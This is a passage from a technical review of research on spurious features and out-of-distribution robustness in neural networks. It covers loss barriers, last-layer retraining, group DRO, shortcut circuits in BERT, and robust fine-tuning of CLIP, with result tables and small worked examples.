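| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% | 89.3% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% | 85.7% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% | 81.1% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% | 72.5% |

When clean images are the ID data, CBFT and ordinary fine-tuning have nearly equal ID accuracy. When the original mixture is the ID data, CBFT trades ID accuracy for OOD accuracy. Compared with fine-tuning at the small learning rate, it loses 17 points of ID accuracy and gains 56 points on random boxes. The test disadvantages last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues designed for data where the cue is present but balanced across classes.

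The barrier term was only partly responsible for CBFT's accuracy on random boxes. CBFT still reached 69.3% without it and 68.8% without the invariance term, so either term alone was nearly enough. But without the barrier term, a correct box raised accuracy from 75.8% to 93%, so the networks still used the box. The barrier term mattered more on CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position together indicated the class. Accuracy on random boxes was 36.4% with the term and 17.5% without it.

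Training for a barrier without the invariance term can produce a new mechanism that is no more robust than the old one. In another dataset, the cue was an attached picture of clothing, with a different kind of clothing for each class. After training with only the clean and barrier terms, networks originally trained with the cue in 80% of images scored 71.3% without the clothing and 20.1% with the correct clothing. Lubana and colleagues explain this as use of the cue in reverse. But the networks scored 22.2% with random clothing, so any clothing seems to have disrupted their predictions.

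### Barriers between identical functions

Two networks that compute exactly the same function can also have a barrier between them. Take a network with two neurons and the output ½[relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x)]. With weights (2, −2), it computes |x|. With weights (−2, 2), it also computes |x|, because the two neurons have only swapped places. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. Reordering the second network's neurons to match the first's removes the barrier.

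To rule this out, Lubana and colleagues used a matching method from *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which reorders one network's neurons to resemble the other's. Finding the best order is computationally intractable for large networks, so the method only approximates it. A barrier may therefore remain after matching simply because the method failed to find a better order.

Networks also have symmetries besides reordering. A network that computes w₂w₁x has the same output with weights (1, 1) as with (10, 0.1), but halfway between them the output is about three times too large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that such rescaling can make barriers arbitrarily large in some networks, even if reordering is allowed. Lubana and colleagues reply that ordinary training rarely finds such unbalanced weights, because weight decay favours layers whose weights are similar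 in size. This is a reasonable answer for rescaling, but transformers have other symmetries that matter in practice.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used a wider class of symmetries to align transformers trained from different random seeds. Besides reordering neurons and attention heads, they rotated the activations that pass from layer to layer and adjusted the weights to undo the rotation, so the aligned model still computes the same function. They trained the alignment to lower the loss near the middle of the line between the two models. The table gives the remaining barriers in units of loss.

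| Models | No alignment | Reordering only | With rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2 language models | 4.35 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

Someone who had tried only reordering might have taken the barrier of 0.45 as a sign of different mechanisms. The conjecture still stands because it already allows for symmetries, but its condition is much harder to check than it seemed. More recently, Li and Shen (2026) achieved near-zero barriers for medium-sized language models and small barriers for models with billions of parameters in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*.

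### The text classifiers again

These results cast some doubt on the barriers between BERT models, because Juneja and colleagues tested only reorderings of neurons. They applied the *Git Re-Basin* method within each attention head, and the best alignment it found left every neuron in place. This is unsurprising for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two usual conditions for a linear connection, a shared early path through training and alignment.

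The shared starting point makes a change of order unlikely, but a rotation can be small enough to happen during fine-tuning. Suppose two models differ only by a rotation of every direction between two layers by an angle φ. If their weights are averaged, the signal through those layers shrinks to cos²(φ/2) of its strength, which is 97% for 20 degrees and 50% for 90 degrees. A small rotation between one pair of layers would therefore do little harm, though the effects could add up over BERT's twelve layers.

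Behaviour on HANS is better evidence against a pure symmetry explanation. Two versions of the same function give the same answers on every example, so symmetry alone could not explain why the clusters differ in overlap accuracy. The different strategies might still not cause the barriers. For example, the order of the first training examples might push a model towards one strategy and also rotate its activations. Researchers could test this by aligning all 100 models with the method of Theus and colleagues, which would not change the models' predictions, and then repeating the clustering. Theus and colleagues did not study fine-tuned text classifiers or OOD accuracy.

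### One basin, several algorithms

A basin in the loss landscape doesn't always correspond to a single algorithm. For example, networks that learn modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) first memorise the training examples and become accurate on new ones only much later. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the circuits for the general method begin to form almost at the start of training, while memorisation still determines nearly all of the output. The network builds both methods at once, and the loss mostly reflects the one that currently dominates.

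If we define basins so strictly that every mixture of algorithms has its own, basins correspond to algorithms by definition. But we could then no longer find basins by plotting the loss or measuring barriers.

### Barriers along the frontier

The clearest measured frontier has no barriers at all. The Camelyon17 classifiers that Teney and colleagues trained on one frozen network differ only in the last layer, and the standard classification loss is a convex function of that layer's weights. For any two of them,

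L(αθA + (1 − α)θB) ≤ αL(θA) + (1 − α)L(θB)

so the barrier height and the convexity gap are both zero, however much the OOD accuracies differ. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that solutions of a linear problem can be joined regardless of their mechanisms. Averaging the weights of a zero-shot CLIP model and its fine-tuned version, which a later section discusses, also gives models with different trade-offs and no barrier between them.

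Models A and C may weight the same features differently even if there is no barrier between them. If there is a barrier, the models can't share all their features in the same form and differ only in the last layer. But the barrier could come from new features, a different rule, a reweighting deeper in the network or a symmetry that the alignment missed.

A barrier could also come from the training procedure. *Git Re-Basin* reports that linear connections between separately trained networks appear only as training proceeds, so a barrier between an early-stopped model, like the most robust one on Waterbirds, and another model may partly reflect the shorter training. As with feature overlap, a barrier between A and C is little evidence that they work differently unless it is higher than the barriers between copies of the same model trained with different seeds and aligned in the same way.

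## Do robust models contain different features, or weight the same ones differently?

A more direct test than measuring a loss barrier is to freeze model A's features and change only the weights that turn them into a prediction. If that makes A as robust as C, then A already had the features it needed.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues call this method deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has three steps:

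1. Train a network with ERM on the original, unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest of the network.
3. Train a new last layer by logistic regression on held-out examples in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

In the third step, the background no longer predicts the kind of bird, so training the new layer should give the background little weight. The balanced set can be small. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) reports that the two smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced set drawn from it contains 532 images. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the third step on ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

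The table gives their results. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person is blond. Only 1% of the training images show blond men. ID accuracy is the average over groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | ID accuracy, before and after | Worst-group accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 98.1%, 94.2% | 74.9%, 92.9% |
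| CelebA | Gender | 95.3%, 91.3% | 46.9%, 88.3% |
| MNLI | Negation words | 82.8%, 82.1% | 65.9%, 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic group | 92.1%, 87.2% | 55.6%, 70.1% |

On all four datasets, the new last layer lowers ID accuracy and raises worst-group accuracy. The two classifiers therefore make different trade-offs with the same features, as the last-layer classifiers on Camelyon17 do. Some of the drop in ID accuracy may instead come from fitting a layer with about 2,000 inputs on only a few hundred images.

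Training the whole network for robustness gives similar accuracy. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues list group DRO at 93.5% ID and 91.4% worst-group accuracy, both slightly below the retrained ERM network. On CelebA, they list group DRO at 92.9% and 88.9%, both slightly above the retrained network.

### The same retraining for ERM and group DRO

Group DRO looks for the model θ that minimises the loss on the worst group,

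max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | g]

In practice, training gives more weight to the groups that currently have the highest loss. This requires a group label for every training example, whereas DFR needs group labels only for the held-out set.

Group DRO could improve worst-group accuracy by learning better features or by weighting the usual ones better. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tested which by applying the same last-layer retraining to networks trained with ERM, group DRO and other robust methods. On Waterbirds, retraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across four image datasets and two text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. On almost every dataset, retraining did not improve the best group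 DRO models, so their last layers were already close to optimal.

Early stopping was one possible explanation for why the most robust Waterbirds model in the first section differed from the others. Izmailov and colleagues also found that early stopping often made a large difference to worst-group accuracy before retraining, but little difference afterwards. Late in training, the networks appear to put more weight on spurious features without losing the core ones.

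Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretrained network mattered more than the training method. They compared 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and those with higher ID accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. Better features therefore seem to improve the available trade-offs between the two accuracies, while the last layer determines which trade-off a model makes.

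Accuracy after retraining only measures how well a linear classifier can read the core feature, so two networks can match on it and still represent the background differently. Waterbirds is also weak evidence about what a network learns during training, because the networks' features come largely from pretraining. A ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new last layer, compared with 92.9% after fine-tuning. Networks trained with ERM and group DRO may therefore have similar bird features simply because they started with them. The satellite images are better evidence of what training does, because fine-tuning improved the features of every network tested on them. ERM still did about as well as group DRO on those images after retraining.

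In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) compared retraining only the last layer with training the whole network at the same ratio of minority to majority examples, for ratios from 0.05 to 1. The two methods had similar worst-group accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. If the features had been the main problem, training the whole network on balanced data should have worked clearly better.

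LaBonte and colleagues had improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17% by retraining the last layer on held-out data, even though that data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from less obvious improvements in group balance, or from comparison with a baseline weakened by its own class-balancing method. Retraining did not help when the group balance was actually the same. On MNLI, a whole network trained in the ordinary way was more robust than any network with a retrained last layer.

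### Features that the last layer cannot separate

Retraining the last layer works only if that layer receives the core feature in a usable form. Suppose one neuron outputs b + g, where b is the evidence from the bird and g is the evidence from the background, and no other neuron's output depends on b or g. The last layer can scale the sum, but it can't change the relative weights of b and g. If a second neuron outputs g alone, the last layer can subtract g from the sum and recover b.

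Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found signs of such mixing in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images show a coloured patch on the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant images for the balanced set and the test set.

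| Group | ERM | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point gain for the group that had the lowest accuracy under ERM. But after retraining, a different group, benign lesions without a patch, has the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose by only 13 points.

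Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero. Some of the remaining neurons responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. This evidence comes from heat maps of where in the image a neuron is active, and Le and colleagues warn that these maps may be inaccurate.

The accuracies are another reason for doubt. Under ERM, pasting a patch onto images of malignant lesions barely changed accuracy, so the errors on those images may have had more to do with how rare they were in training. After retraining, accuracy on them was 13 points higher with a patch than without. Every patch on a malignant image was pasted, and pasted patches may look different from real ones, so the new layer may have learned a new shortcut, treating pasted patches as a sign of malignancy.

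Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the mixing with interventions. They used images that join a photograph, which determines the label, to a handwritten digit, which is spuriously correlated with it. For each image they replaced one part at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed. The core effect percentage is the average of

E(core) / (E(core) + E(spurious))

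where E(core) is the change from replacing the photograph and E(spurious) the change from replacing the digit. It was 69.9% for ERM, 81.6% after DFR and 95.6% for a network trained without the spurious correlation. DFR had therefore removed only part of the reliance on the digit.

Chew and Wang trace the problem to the pooling layer, a standard component of convolutional networks. The convolutional layers produce grids of activations, and the photograph and the digit activate different positions in the same grid. The pooling layer then averages each grid into a single number, which mixes the two. Chew and Wang replaced this average with a small attention module that can weight each position differently. They trained the module and a new last layer on the balanced data, keeping the convolutional layers frozen. The core effect percentage rose to 95.2%.

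So the network had a separate representation of the photograph, but lost it just before the last layer. This still counts as weighting the same features differently, provided the reweighting can happen earlier in the network. Accuracy rose less than the core effect percentage did. On Waterbirds, accuracy on images where bird and background conflict rose from 73.3% with DFR to 74.6% with the new module. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the new module did no better than DFR.

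The Waterbirds networks in this comparison started from random weights, and DFR raised their accuracy on the conflicting images by only 6 points, from 67.4%. This small gain is further evidence that the much higher accuracies on Waterbirds depend on pretraining.

### Which layers are responsible?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested two older convolutional networks (VGG-11 and ResNet-18), a modern one (ConvNeXt), and a vision transformer (DeiT), all starting from ImageNet weights. They used clean data, in which the spurious cue was unrelated to the label, and skewed data, in which it matched the label in 127 of every 128 images. They trained some layers of a network on one kind of data and the remaining layers on the other, then measured the error on clean test images.

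Training only the last layer on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra error that skewed training causes. On Waterbirds, it removed 67% for both older networks, 69% for the transformer and 80% for ConvNeXt. Most of the damage could therefore be repaired in the last layer in all four architectures, but the earlier layers had also lost some of the information needed to recognise the birds.

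More surprisingly, when the earlier layers were trained on clean data and only the last layer on skewed data, the network had almost none of the extra error on Waterbirds or on CIFAR-10 images with a digit as a watermark, and at most 17.5% of it on CelebA. Training the last layer on skewed data apparently does little harm unless the earlier layers have learned to represent the spurious feature in a form the last layer can use.

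Networks with clean earlier layers also made more errors on fully skewed images. If the skewed data are the ID data, these networks trade ID accuracy for OOD accuracy, and their earlier layers differ from those of the other networks. The robust model may have the same core features as the other model but represent the spurious feature more weakly. But the layers learned from different data, so the experiment doesn't show that models trained on a single dataset would differ in this way.

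### When ordinary training fails to learn the core feature

DFR cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case with images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, they could not recover the photograph's class well from the network's features. They could when the digit matched the label in 99% of the training images, or when a simpler image, such as an item of clothing, replaced the photograph.

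Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, give a more general condition. ERM learns the core feature well if that feature is less noisy than the spurious one, meaning that it disagrees with the training labels less. They prove this for a linear network with two layers. The label y is the core signal c plus noise with variance η²(core). In the training data, the spurious feature is y plus noise with variance η²(spu), and in the test data it is only the noise. The lowest training loss comes from putting a weight of

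α = η²(spu) / (η²(core) + η²(spu))

on the core feature and 1 − α on the spurious one. If η(core) is smaller than η(spu), then after long training and a new last layer, the test loss is at most 1 + η²(core)/η²(spu) times the best possible loss. If η(core) is larger, the loss can stay far above the best possible.

A network with only one hidden feature shows why. That feature is a mixture of the core and spurious features, and retraining can only rescale it. Suppose c has variance 1, the core noise has variance 0.1 and the spurious noise has variance 0.4. Then α is 0.8, and the best rescaling adds 0.02 to the unavoidable error of 0.1. If the two noise variances are swapped, α is 0.2. Scaling up the small core part then also scales up the spurious noise, so the best rescaling adds 0.62 to the unavoidable error of 0.4.

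Ye and colleagues tested this on real images by flipping labels. They retrained the last layer once on features from the original ImageNet network and once on features from the same network after ERM training. On Waterbirds, where the spurious noise is 5%, ERM training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when the core feature had no noise. It began to lower accuracy at 6% core noise, and the loss reached 5.5 points at 10%. The condition isn't an exact threshold, since ERM training still helped slightly on CelebA with 10% core noise and 6% spurious noise.

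The proposed remedy is to choose some of the pretrained features without looking at the labels, freeze them, and train the rest as usual. On Waterbirds with 10% core noise, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ERM. Both networks had a retrained last layer, so the difference must come from their features. ERM had weakened useful features that the pretrained network already had. The same may happen when CLIP is fine-tuned.

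This limits how far the Waterbirds results generalise. The calculation in the second section produced a steep trade-off because the spurious feature predicted the ID labels better than the core feature did. Ye and colleagues expect ERM to learn the core feature badly under those conditions. Waterbirds has no core noise by their measure, so it is a favourable case for the view that only the weights differ. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of how networks learn shortcuts, calls it a "tenuous" assumption that networks learn both kinds of feature and just weight them badly in the last layer.

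### A shortcut as a building block

In text classifiers, the robust strategy may need the same components as the shortcut. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) studied this in a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, using HANS as the OOD data. It searched for subnetworks, which are smaller models made by removing some of BERT's attention heads. These heads carry information from one word to another. The search chose which heads to keep so that the subnetwork's predictions matched the full model's as closely as possible, and it replaced each removed head's activation with its average.

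Twelve searches with different random seeds, each removing half of the model's components, found subnetworks that scored within about 3 points of the full model on MNLI but varied widely on HANS. One subnetwork correctly classified 41.4% of the examples with subject and object swapped and 18.0% of those with a clause after "if", while another scored 19.5% and 50.2%. This compares parts of a single model at roughly equal in-distribution accuracy. With 70% of the components removed, the subnetworks still reached 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost every type of HANS example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

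One explanation would be that BERT contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the robust strategy, and that training eventually favours one of them. Such competition may explain why networks generalise late on tasks such as modular addition. It leads to two predictions, and Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence against both:

- The subnetworks should have few heads in common. In fact, nine of BERT's 144 heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that relied entirely on the shortcut. By chance, the expected overlap among the twelve smallest subnetworks is far below one head.
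- The number of components needed to match the full model should fall as the model starts to generalise. On HANS it rose sharply, while on MNLI it stayed about the same.

The same nine heads were already in the subnetworks before the model began to generalise. Four of them connect words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis, which is necessary for detecting word overlap.

Removing these heads made the model less robust, which suggests that they don't only serve the shortcut. Removing one head lowered accuracy on the swapped sentences from 86.7% to 45.4%, and removing three lowered it to 3.6%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by only 3 points. The heads that allow the model to generalise apparently use the output of the heads that detect overlap. This makes sense, because a model must match the two occurrences of "doctor" before it can detect that the word has changed from subject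 to object. The name "heuristic core" is therefore slightly misleading, since these heads produce a shortcut only when the rest of the model doesn't process their output enough.

Here the robust model has the shortcut's features and others built on them. Retraining the last layer of one of the smallest subnetworks would probably not make it robust, because it lacks the heads that build on those features. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they caution that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalise differently.

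### When each answer holds

The evidence that models share features but weight them differently is strongest when pretraining has already supplied the core feature, or when that feature predicts the training labels more reliably than the spurious one. The last layer must also be able to separate the two features. Waterbirds and CelebA largely meet these conditions, and on these datasets, models with different trade-offs between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can share one frozen network and differ only in their last layer. If the features are mixed just before the last layer, the models may still share them, but the reweighting has to happen earlier in the network.

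Robust and ERM models are more likely to contain different features when the core feature is noisier than the spurious one, or when the spurious feature is much simpler and matches the label in every training example. The robust model may then have a core feature that the ERM model never learned or has partly lost. The robust model can also represent the spurious feature more weakly than the ERM model does. When the robust rule requires further processing of the shortcut's features, as in BERT, the robust model must keep the components the shortcut uses and add others.

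## What happens to a pretrained image model's features when fine-tuning costs it robustness?

A pretrained network can have good features before any training on a task's data, and Ye and colleagues found that ERM can weaken them. Much of the research on this problem uses CLIP, a family of image models that OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder g and a text encoder h, trained together on images and captions from the web. Training makes g(x) and h(s) similar when caption s belongs to image x and dissimilar otherwise.

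CLIP can therefore classify images without training on the task. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the model chooses the class whose caption is most similar to the image:

prediction = argmax over classes j of g(x) · h(sⱼ)

This is zero-shot classification. The caption vectors serve as the last layer's weights, so researchers can also fine-tune the model like any other classifier, starting from those weights.

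The usual experiment fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on five related datasets. ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. In-distribution (ID) accuracy means accuracy on ImageNet, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy means average accuracy on the five shifted datasets, although ImageNet is not strictly in-distribution for a zero-shot model. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), fine-tuning a CLIP ViT-B/16 vision transformer raised ID accuracy from 68.3% to 81.3% and lowered OOD accuracy from 58.1% to 53.8%.

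### How fine-tuning can distort features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) gave an early explanation of such losses in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared three ways of adapting CLIP and other pretrained networks: fine-tuning the whole network, training only a new last layer on frozen features, and training the new last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. The table averages their results over six ID and ten OOD datasets.

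| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The first two methods make different trade-offs, but the third beats both, so neither is on the frontier.

The explanation comes from a linear network with output v · Bx, where B computes the features and v is the last layer. Each gradient step changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so the features in all other directions stay as they were after pretraining. But v is trained to fit the changed features, and the same v is then applied to the unchanged ones.

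As a small example, suppose the true output is 15x₁ + 15x₂, but x₂ is zero in all the training data. The pretrained network has a single feature, 4x₁ + 4x₂, which combines the inputs in the right proportions. Training only the last layer gives this feature a weight of 3.75, which makes the output correct for every input.

Suppose fine-tuning starts with a last-layer weight of zero and takes very small steps. The last-layer weight v and the feature's weight on x₁, called b, grow together, and b² − v² stays at 16. Training ends when bv = 15, at b = 5 and v = 3. The feature is then 5x₁ + 4x₂ and the output is 15x₁ + 12x₂, which fits the training data exactly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero. Training the last layer first helps because it brings v to 3.75, where the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

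Both networks use x₁ and x₂, neither of which is spurious. Fine-tuning has only changed their proportions inside the feature. Because this difference in weighting lies deeper than the last layer, a new last layer can't restore the original proportions, just as it couldn't separate b and g when one neuron output their sum.

For linear networks of this kind, Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on OOD error that holds throughout fine-tuning, so early stopping can't avoid it. The bound is higher when the initial last layer is further from the correct one, and lower when the pretrained features are less accurate. Real networks behaved similarly. Even when the researchers used OOD accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on the OOD datasets, compared with 67.1% for training only the last layer.

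The effect requires good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning was better on both the ID and OOD versions of an animal dataset (96% and 71%, against 92% and 66%). Fine-tuning was also better on CIFAR-10.1, a close replica of CIFAR-10.

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved. On the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. When the last layer was trained first, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009. Without that step, the ID features moved further than the OOD features, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%. In the theory's linear model, features along directions absent from the training data do not move at all. The measurement is therefore better evidence that large changes to the features are harmful than it is for the specific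 mechanism.

### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed WiSE-FT, a simple way to recover the lost robustness. It averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, as Juneja and colleagues did with pairs of BERT models. The share given to the fine-tuned model is α. Accuracy stays high as α goes from 0 to 1, so varying it gives a series of models without further training. These are the results for ViT-B/16.

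| α | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.20 | 76.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.40 | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.50 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.65 | 82.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.80 | 82.5% | 58.9% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% |

ID and OOD accuracy both rise up to α = 0.40, and neither improves beyond 0.65. They trade off only between those values, where ID accuracy rises by 2.1 points and OOD accuracy falls by 2.1 points. The model at α = 0.50 beats both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on both measures. A study that compares only those two models is therefore not comparing points on the frontier, even though one has better ID accuracy and the other has better OOD accuracy.

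The range of α over which ID and OOD accuracy trade off also depends on the OOD dataset. On ImageNet-V2 there is no trade-off, because the model at α = 0.70 has the best ID and OOD accuracy. On ImageNet-A, increasing α from 0.30 to 0.65 raises ID accuracy from 78.9% to 82.6% and lowers OOD accuracy from 54.6% to 48.9%.

Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned only the last layer, which helps distinguish changes in the features from changes in how the same features are weighted. With the encoder frozen, ID accuracy rose from 68.4% to 79.9%, while OOD accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered OOD accuracy by 4.3 points, and ID accuracy was just 1.4 points higher than with the encoder frozen. A larger CLIP model lost 0.8 points of OOD accuracy when only the last layer was fine-tuned and 4.8 points when the whole network was. Most of the lost robustness therefore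 seems to come from changes inside the encoder.

Some of those changes are useful, however. On the path between the zero-shot and the trained last layer, no model exceeded 80.0% ID or 61.1% OOD accuracy. The whole-network average at α = 0.40 beats both figures. Fine-tuning the encoder evidently taught it something that helps on both distributions, and averaging kept much of that while undoing some of the damage. (Other last layers on the same frozen features might do better than the ones on this path.)

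The learning rate also affects robustness. Two rates that differed tenfold gave ID accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart. Much of the lost robustness therefore came with almost no gain in ID accuracy.

### Comparing the features with a sparse autoencoder

The accuracies don't show which features changed. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. They trained an SAE on the image representations of the zero-shot ViT-B/16, then applied the same SAE to fine-tuned versions of the model. The SAE has 2,048 features, of which 16 are active for any one image. The last two rows of the table are for models trained with penalties described below.

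| Model | CKA with zero-shot | FVU | Feature overlap with zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| L2 penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE penalty (SAE-FT) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Morelli and colleagues conclude that standard fine-tuning erases about 80% of the model's concepts. Even taken at face value, the overlap implies a somewhat smaller loss. If each model has 16 active features for an image, an overlap of 0.19 means they share about 5, so about 11 of the original 16 are gone. An overlap of 0.43 means about 10 remain.

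The larger problem is that the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned model's representations worse than guessing their average would (FVU of 1.28), so a feature that seems to have vanished may only have changed direction. The overlap for WiSE-FT is a little more trustworthy, but the SAE still leaves most of the variance unexplained (FVU of 0.65).

CKA doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't use the SAE. It also ignores rotations, so a value of 0.40 means that fine-tuning did more than rotate the representation. But that value doesn't show that any feature was lost. Suppose a model has ten uncorrelated features of equal variance, keeps all ten, and gains another with 7.2 times the variance of each. Its CKA with the original model would also be 0.40. Fine-tuning on ImageNet could well have a similar effect by greatly strengthening the features that separate the thousand classes.

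*Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) compared zero-shot and fine-tuned models layer by layer and often found a large drop in CKA at the encoder's last layer. The SAE was trained on the encoder's output, so it may have measured the point where the two models differ most.

### Does preserving the features make a model robust?

Morelli and colleagues used their SAE to design a new fine-tuning method, SAE-FT. Let r₀ and r be the representations of an image before and during fine-tuning, s₀ and s the corresponding lists of SAE features, and W the SAE's decoder. The method adds two penalties to the classification loss:

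L(residual) = ‖(r − r₀) − W(s − s₀)‖²

L(new) = (1/p) Σ |sₖ|, summed over the features k that were inactive in s₀

Here p is the size of the dictionary. The first penalty discourages any change that the dictionary can't express. The second discourages activating features that the zero-shot model did not activate for the same image. Since 16 features are always active, a feature can drop out only if another replaces it, so the second penalty also discourages removals. The model can still make its existing features stronger or weaker.

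Morelli and colleagues give the example of a picture of a pirate ship that the zero-shot model classified as a schooner, another kind of sailing ship. In that model, the most active feature was associated with schooners and the second most active with pirate ships. After SAE-FT, the order was reversed and the model classified the picture correctly, although the schooner feature was still active. This looks like a reweighting of shared features. But they did not switch off either feature to see whether the prediction changed, so the example doesn't establish that the reordering caused the correction.

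The average cosine similarity between an image's active features and the vector for its correct class also rose, from 0.058 in the zero-shot model to 0.086 after SAE-FT and 0.071 after fine-tuning with the L2 penalty. This again fits reweighting, though almost any training that improves classification should push the representation towards the correct class.

The next table gives the accuracies for ViT-B/16. OOD accuracy here is the average over four of the shifted datasets, without ObjectNet.

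| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

WiSE-FT again beats both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model, so the low overlap between those two is not a difference between models on the frontier. The accuracies for standard fine-tuning and WiSE-FT also come from different earlier papers. The fine-tuned model that Wortsman and colleagues used for WiSE-FT had a lower OOD accuracy on these four datasets (54.9%) than the fine-tuned model in the table, so the first three rows are not points on a single path.

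The L2 penalty adds λ‖r − r₀‖² to the loss, which keeps the whole representation close to the original without using a dictionary. Its accuracies differ from SAE-FT's by 0.1 points, no more than the standard deviation between SAE-FT runs, but its feature overlap is lower, at 0.67 against 0.78. Both models have an FVU close to the zero-shot model's, so the overlap figures are meaningful. Preserving more of the named features brought almost no extra robustness. Morelli and colleagues describe SAE-FT's gain over direct penalties on the representation as marginal.

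Photographs from wildlife cameras, which the zero-shot model classifies badly, are a partial exception. SAE-FT had an OOD score of 38.1 on them, and the L2 penalty had 34.7. These scores are macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, and the standard deviation between SAE-FT runs was 1.6. The two methods tied on satellite images.

The results also depend more on the choice of dictionary than they should if the method works by protecting the model's real concepts. Doubling the dictionary to 4,096 features lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 52.6% to 48.3%. Allowing 32 active features instead of 16 lowered it to 46.3%, while ID accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. The researchers did not retune the penalty strengths for each dictionary, which may explain some of the loss.

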